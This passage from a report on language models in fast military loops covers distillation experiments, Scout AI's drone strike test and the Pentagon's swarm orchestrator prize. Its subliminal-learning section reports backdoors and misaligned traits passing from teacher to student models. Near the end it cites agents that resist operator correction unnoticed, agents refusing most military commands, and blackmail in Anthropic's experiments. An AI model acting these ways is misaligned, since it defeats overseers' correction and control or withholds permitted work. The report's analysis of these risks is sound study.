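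The published breakdown covers only Jev, and these tasks have no paused version, so it is unclear how much of the failure delay caused. Poor planning probably caused much of it. With the clock paused, Jev won none of its 20 games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. It did better when conventional software did more of the work. In four of ten paused robot-arm tasks, such as closing a drawer, Jev chose the movements, a script carried them out, and every run succeeded.

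### Rules that a slow model writes between games

GPT-6.1 Sol was almost useless in RealtimeBench's live games, but it could still teach a faster model to play them. *The World Won't Wait* describes a method in which GPT-6.1 Sol works between games and Jev plays alone:

1. Jev plays ten practice tasks in each game with the clock running.
2. GPT-6.1 Sol studies the failures, goes back to saved moments with the game paused or slowed, and tries other moves.
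3. It writes draft rules, Jev tries them at normal speed, and GPT-6.1 Sol revises them.
4. The new rules replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's average score on ten separate tasks.

One rule for Mario could be to release the jump button before trying to jump again. After two rounds, Jev's average on held-out test tasks had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The process cost about $24 in API fees. GPT-6.1 Sol had averaged 43.9 with the clock paused, so the rules closed about a third of the gap between Jev's initial live score and the slow model's score with unlimited time.

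Practice seems to have been essential. In one round of teaching, rules that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote from the failures alone left Jev at 13.08, slightly below where it started. Jev reached 14.14 when only GPT-6.1 Sol practised, 13.07 when only Jev did, and 19.35 when both did. The comparison is not exact because the variants had different amounts of practice. Still, a model that wrote rules for an air defence system from old reports alone might also achieve little.

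The military could run such a process overnight after each attack if it had a simulator that could return to the moment of a failed interception. The rules would be only as good as the simulation of the enemy. Even in these games, the results were much better on the tasks used to select the rules than on new tasks. In the obstacle game Temple, the first round raised Jev's score from 3.65 to 47.04 on the selection tasks, but only from 10.86 to 24.90 on the new ones.

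Rules written for one model can also harm another. Jev's rules doubled the average score of a smaller decision model, StartLux 4B, and raised the average of the larger StartLux 27B. But they lowered StartLux 27B's Tetris score from 33 to 24, so a military that replaced its fast model would have to retest the old rules. *The World Won't Wait* also warns that a teacher's errors can pass into the rules, and that a fast model can repeat those errors many times before a person intervenes.

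### Whether the fast model is still a narrow system

On one reading, these methods weaken the distinction between fast narrow systems and slow general models. The large model makes its judgements beforehand, and a small model trained on them can apply them in the loop within a few tenths of a second. In the Tornado's case, a teacher could have worked through thousands of simulated tracks, including friendly aircraft returning to base with broken transponders. The student could then have recognised the pattern in a third of a second, without a network connection.

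The opposite reading is that the methods confirm the separation, because the model running in the loop doesn't deliberate. It chooses from a list someone else wrote, and it often fails when a task needs a plan. If the Tornado's situation had combined failures that none of the simulations included, the student would have returned a probability without working out what was different.

The second reading better describes a student trained only to tell missiles from aircraft, which is a narrow automated system even if a frontier model supplied its training data. That reading fits Jev and the Decisions API less well, because they accept new questions and options each time they are used. An officer could add "friendly aircraft with a broken transponder" to the list of options an hour before an attack without retraining the model. The latency argument leaves out models like these, which are fast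 and general but do not reason at length.

So the argument may be right about which software runs in the fastest loops and still mislead people about where that software's judgement comes from. A commander who hears that only a narrow system controls the gun might not ask which large model labelled that system's training data.

Distillation also makes some objections about testing easier to answer. The 3,000 trials needed for the earlier reliability target would take about seven minutes at 0.14 seconds each, and software can mark the answers because they all come from a fixed list. Engineers would still have to write realistic trials and rerun them each time they retrained the fast model. The fast model may also refuse to answer. The Decisions API refused some of Chen and colleagues' requests, and gave the same refusal when a request was repeated.

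### Whether the student inherits the teacher's dispositions

A student model inherits some of its teacher's errors by copying the teacher's labels. If the teacher labels too many civilian trucks as missile launchers, the student learns to do the same. Auditors can look for these errors by checking a sample of the labels.

Subliminal learning is harder to detect. In experiments first published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generate apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They removed any data that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning it had learned harmful behaviour, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for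 the original model.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks and warns that behavioural audits may miss an inherited disposition that nobody thought to test for. Students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so testing for the teacher's exact trait might not be enough. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular input, can pass to a student in the same way. An enemy who had tampered with the teacher might therefore be able to control how the student responds to a certain radar pattern.

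Researchers have a partial explanation. A trait changes which token the teacher would choose at a few points in its output, and hiding those points from the student removes most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the trait acts like a fixed push on the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar push as it imitates the output.

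The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same original model. A review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), reports that it does not appear when the original models differ, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which a trait did cross between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk may be lower for developers who retrain all of a student's weights.

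These experiments mostly used students that generate text, so they are indirect evidence about decision models. But many decision models are retrained language models and could plausibly be affected. TypeSafe has not published Jev's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether Jev had a teacher or, if so, which model it was.

An inherited disposition would look different in a model that only chooses from a list. The blackmail in Anthropic's experiments required several steps and the ability to write, and a model that sorts radar tracks could not do anything similar. A small bias is a more plausible danger. If the teacher tended to overestimate threats, the student might give a doubtful aircraft a 0.92 probability of being hostile when the evidence supports 0.88, and a system with a threshold of 0.9 would fire. A decision model writes no reasoning that could reveal the bias, so engineers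 could detect it only by comparing many of the model's answers with the truth or by examining its weights.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* takes the second approach and identifies inherited traits from the changes in a student's weights, without access to the training data. A developer can also reduce the risk by choosing a teacher and a student from different model families. This does not prevent ordinary copying, because a student from any family will learn from wrong labels.

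## Scout AI's drone strike test: a large model directing small ones

A large model can keep running during a mission and direct smaller models, instead of passing its judgement to a faster system beforehand. Scout AI, a start-up in Sunnyvale, California, tested this arrangement with a live explosive and released a video of the test on 18 February 2026.

### From a command to a destroyed truck

The test, in central California, used an off-road vehicle that carried and released drones. A person entered a command into software called Fury Orchestrator. Scout AI gives the example of a command to destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield and send confirmation. *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* (Jacobs) reports that a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated it to models with about 10 billion parameters on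 the vehicle and the drones. These smaller models then commanded the software that drove the vehicle and flew the drones. Scout AI (2026) says the orchestrator submits its plan to the commander for approval before carrying it out.

| Stage | Who or what decided | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the truck as the target | A person | Not given |
| Planning and dividing up the work | The large model | Not given |
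| Approving the plan | A person | Not given |
| Driving to the release point and launching the drones | The small model on the vehicle, with its driving software | Minutes |
| Finding the truck | Probably the small models on the drones | Not given |
| Final approach and detonation | Probably the small model on one drone, with its flight software | Seconds |
| Assessing the damage | The orchestrator | Not given |

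The account is least clear about the last seconds. Jacobs writes that one drone "received computational clearance" to detonate, but doesn't say which software gave it. Scout AI says that once a drone identifies the target, the orchestrator redirects the other vehicles and arranges what happens next. The large model may therefore have been working shortly before the explosion, although nothing suggests that it steered the drone or timed the detonation.

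A slow model would have had trouble stopping the attack. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 500 metres in about 17 seconds. If the large model had started a 16-second reasoning step when the drone was 500 metres from the truck, the drone would have been 20 metres away by the time the model answered. The truck was apparently parked, so the earlier plan still worked. If someone had walked up to the truck during the drone's approach, only a person watching or a faster layer of software could have called off the strike in time.

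Neither account gives the models' response times, the hardware, the number of attempts or where the large model ran. They also don't mention whether other vehicles were nearby, which matters because finding a blue truck in an empty field is easy, but picking the right one in a car park could be the hardest part of the mission.

The strike's degree of autonomy is also debatable. Intelligence Community News repeats the company's description, "fully autonomous", while Scout AI's February announcement says a human operator stayed in the loop as a supervisor. A person selected the truck, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. But if the person selected it by describing it, the software had to identify which object matched the description and could have picked the wrong blue truck.

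### How the layers divide the time

Robot designers often split control into layers that run at different speeds. A slow planner sets goals, a faster model picks actions to meet them, and a conventional controller keeps the machine stable. Each lower layer follows the latest instruction from above until a new one arrives, so the planner's delay causes no problem as long as its last instruction still fits the situation.

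Figure, a humanoid-robot company run by the brother of Scout AI's chief executive, published one such design in 2025. In its Helix system, a seven-billion-parameter model interprets the scene and the spoken request seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller network updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. A 2026 version added a balance layer that runs 1,000 times a second. Nvidia's GR00T N1, also from 2025, runs its two layers about 10 and 120 times a second. The open-source drone autopilot PX4 corrects the aircraft's tilt about 250 times a second.

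The large models in Helix and GR00T are fast partly because they pass a set of numbers straight to the next network instead of writing text. Fury's orchestrator gives each vehicle its task in words, which people can read but take longer to produce.

With the delays used earlier for a reasoning step and a short answer, a drone at 30 metres per second would travel these distances between decisions:

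| Layer | Time between decisions | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that reasons | 16 seconds | 480 metres |
| Model that gives a short order | 1.5 seconds | 45 metres |
| Flight controller | 0.004 seconds | 12 centimetres |

A vehicle moves badly when a language model does the controller's job. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) describes how three researchers had leading language models drive a rented Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. The car moved in "short, deliberate lurches". Fury avoids this by leaving each vehicle's flight controller and driving software unmodified. The orchestrator reads the vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle already accepts.

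That format lets software reject instructions that the vehicle does not support, though the software cannot catch valid instructions that are wrong. If the orchestrator confused feet with metres, it could send the drone to more than three times the intended altitude or less than a third of it, and the flight controller would hold the drone there.

On the most likely reading, the last seconds of this test fit the latency argument, because the large model planned the attack and smaller, simpler software finished it. But the large model also chose how to carry out the strike and which vehicles to send. An error in its plan could have sent a drone to the wrong place at full speed, however long the plan had taken to write. The test also blurs the line between narrow systems and language models, because the drones carried general-purpose models that Scout AI had retrained for planning and perception,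 rather than narrow systems like Phalanx.

### What fits aboard a drone

Memory is the first constraint on what can run aboard. At 4 bits per weight, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 5 gigabytes and a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 50. Memory speed also limits how fast a model writes, as it does on data-centre GPUs:

**maximum tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights**

The table applies this to two computers that Nvidia sells for robots. Scout AI has not said what it uses.

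| Model | Jetson Orin NX (16 GB, about 100 GB per second, about 25 watts) | Jetson AGX Thor (128 GB, about 270 GB per second, up to 130 watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 20 tokens per second | 54 tokens per second |
| 100 billion parameters | Does not fit | About 5 tokens per second |

On the smaller computer, a 30-token order from the small model takes at least 1.5 seconds. The large model would fit on the bigger computer, but a 900-token reasoning step would take nearly three minutes. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, so they would be several times faster, but they need just as much memory. Kang and colleagues found that storing weights at 4 bits can also damage a model's judgement.

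Power and weight matter more on a drone than on a truck. If a small drone uses 250 watts to hover, a 25-watt computer shortens its flight by about 9%, and a 130-watt computer by about a third. The computer's weight shortens the flight further, because the power needed to hover rises faster than the weight does. Adding half a kilogram of computer and cooling to a two-kilogram drone raises the power it needs to hover by about 40%.

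These numbers support Scout AI's decision to run small models on the drones and the large one somewhere with more power. Defense and Munitions reports that the company's second-generation hardware is more than 90% smaller than earlier versions and uses significantly less power. But Scout AI introduced it on a ground vehicle, so it is not clear that a small drone could carry it.

### The Pentagon's prize for voice-controlled swarms

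In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that does much the same job as Fury. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls for technology that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet. The Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones and other uncrewed weapons, are joint sponsors of the challenge.

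Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance to companies. One tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A language model could take ten seconds to interpret that order, because it would have to do so only once. Narrow software could then watch the line for hours and react in a fraction of a second, though its reaction would still depend on how the language model had interpreted "threat".

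Under the guidance, the software should also keep working when communications are interrupted, and it may eventually have to run without the cloud. That could be a problem for OpenAI, whose Pentagon agreement limits its models to the cloud.

OpenAI is a partner in two of the winning bids, one led by the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition. Its model would turn voice commands into digital instructions but have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). SpaceX and xAI won with a joint proposal, and Palantir was also selected.

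Anthropic's unsuccessful proposal gave Claude a larger role. ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026) reports that Claude would have translated commands and also coordinated the fleet, but would not have chosen targets or made weapons decisions. Anthropic thought the proposal did not cross its red line because a person could monitor and stop the swarm.

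Google was selected but withdrew on 11 February. It officially cited a lack of resources, although the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

DroneDJ (2026) reports that several people familiar with the contest want generative AI to only translate. That limit would keep the model out of firing decisions, but translation still involves judgement, as the order about Line Bravo shows. The limit may also be hard to maintain, because the later of the contest's five phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

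The Pentagon planned to finish the contest in about six months, but in mid-November it was still promising to publish results at the end, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* explains that evaluators have tested entries live and checked whether they reduce the operator's workload, and that companies that fail a round drop out. The department has not said who remains. Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the organisers, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, now come under a new office for uncrewed systems.

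### Whether language models will spread to the drones themselves

*LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, an essay in the newsletter Carnegie AI Safety, starts with the narrow software that already lets Ukrainian drones finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. One module, the TFL-1, costs between $150 and $620. The operator marks a target on a screen, and the module completes the attack.

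The essay calls running language models aboard drones the logical next step. The models would direct the vision, flight and navigation software and could manage a mission from launch to detonation. One person could command a swarm in ordinary language. In the essay's example from the Iran war, data about a target leaves the country, passes through Maven and comes back as an order to a weapon. This could take hours. If drones carrying language models were already circling nearby, they could receive the data directly, then plan and carry out the strike within minutes.

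This forecast is plausible and does not require fast models. Almost all the time saved comes from having drones nearby and removing the relays and human reviews, so a 16-second reasoning step would hardly affect the total. The essay acknowledges that the same change would remove most of the chances for people to catch a mistake.

The forecast is weaker on communications. The essay argues that an onboard model is limited by the information it receives, so the United States and China would gain most because they have the satellites and aircraft to collect it. But a drone needs an onboard model most when jamming has cut it off from that information. The essay suggests directional optical links, which are hard to jam but need a clear line of sight. Where no link works, a drone has only its own sensors and the information loaded before launch. For a marked target, a $150 module may then work as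 well as a language model.

### Reliability across several models

Horowitz, commenting on Scout AI's test, accepted that the United States has to try such technology to stay competitive. But he thought it was hard to verify that these models behave reliably and securely, given that civilian versions sometimes fail at far simpler tasks such as online shopping.

Layers add to the difficulty because errors accumulate across them, as they do over the steps of a long task. Three layers that each work 95% of the time and fail independently would complete about 86% of missions. Testing each layer alone would also miss errors in what they pass to each other, such as a target description that the planner and the drone's model interpret differently. One successful strike is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

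Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) say that an agent, unlike an older drone that follows waypoints, can misinterpret an instruction, and can resist an operator's correction without anyone noticing. The same article cites a paper in which agents built on well-known language models rejected about 98% of military commands. That figure is hard to reconcile with the military's heavy use of Claude in Maven, so it probably depends on the kind of command. Retraining a model for combat, as Scout AI does, could reduce refusals, but it could also remove those that would stop an unlawful order.

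Scout AI says it designs its software to follow rules of engagement and the Geneva Conventions. Its engineers can replay field tests with synchronized video, vehicle data and spoken notes, according to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*. These recordings should help them trace a mistake to the layer where it occurred, provided they also include the orders passed between the models. The company estimated that the system would need at least another year of development after the test before it was ready to deploy.
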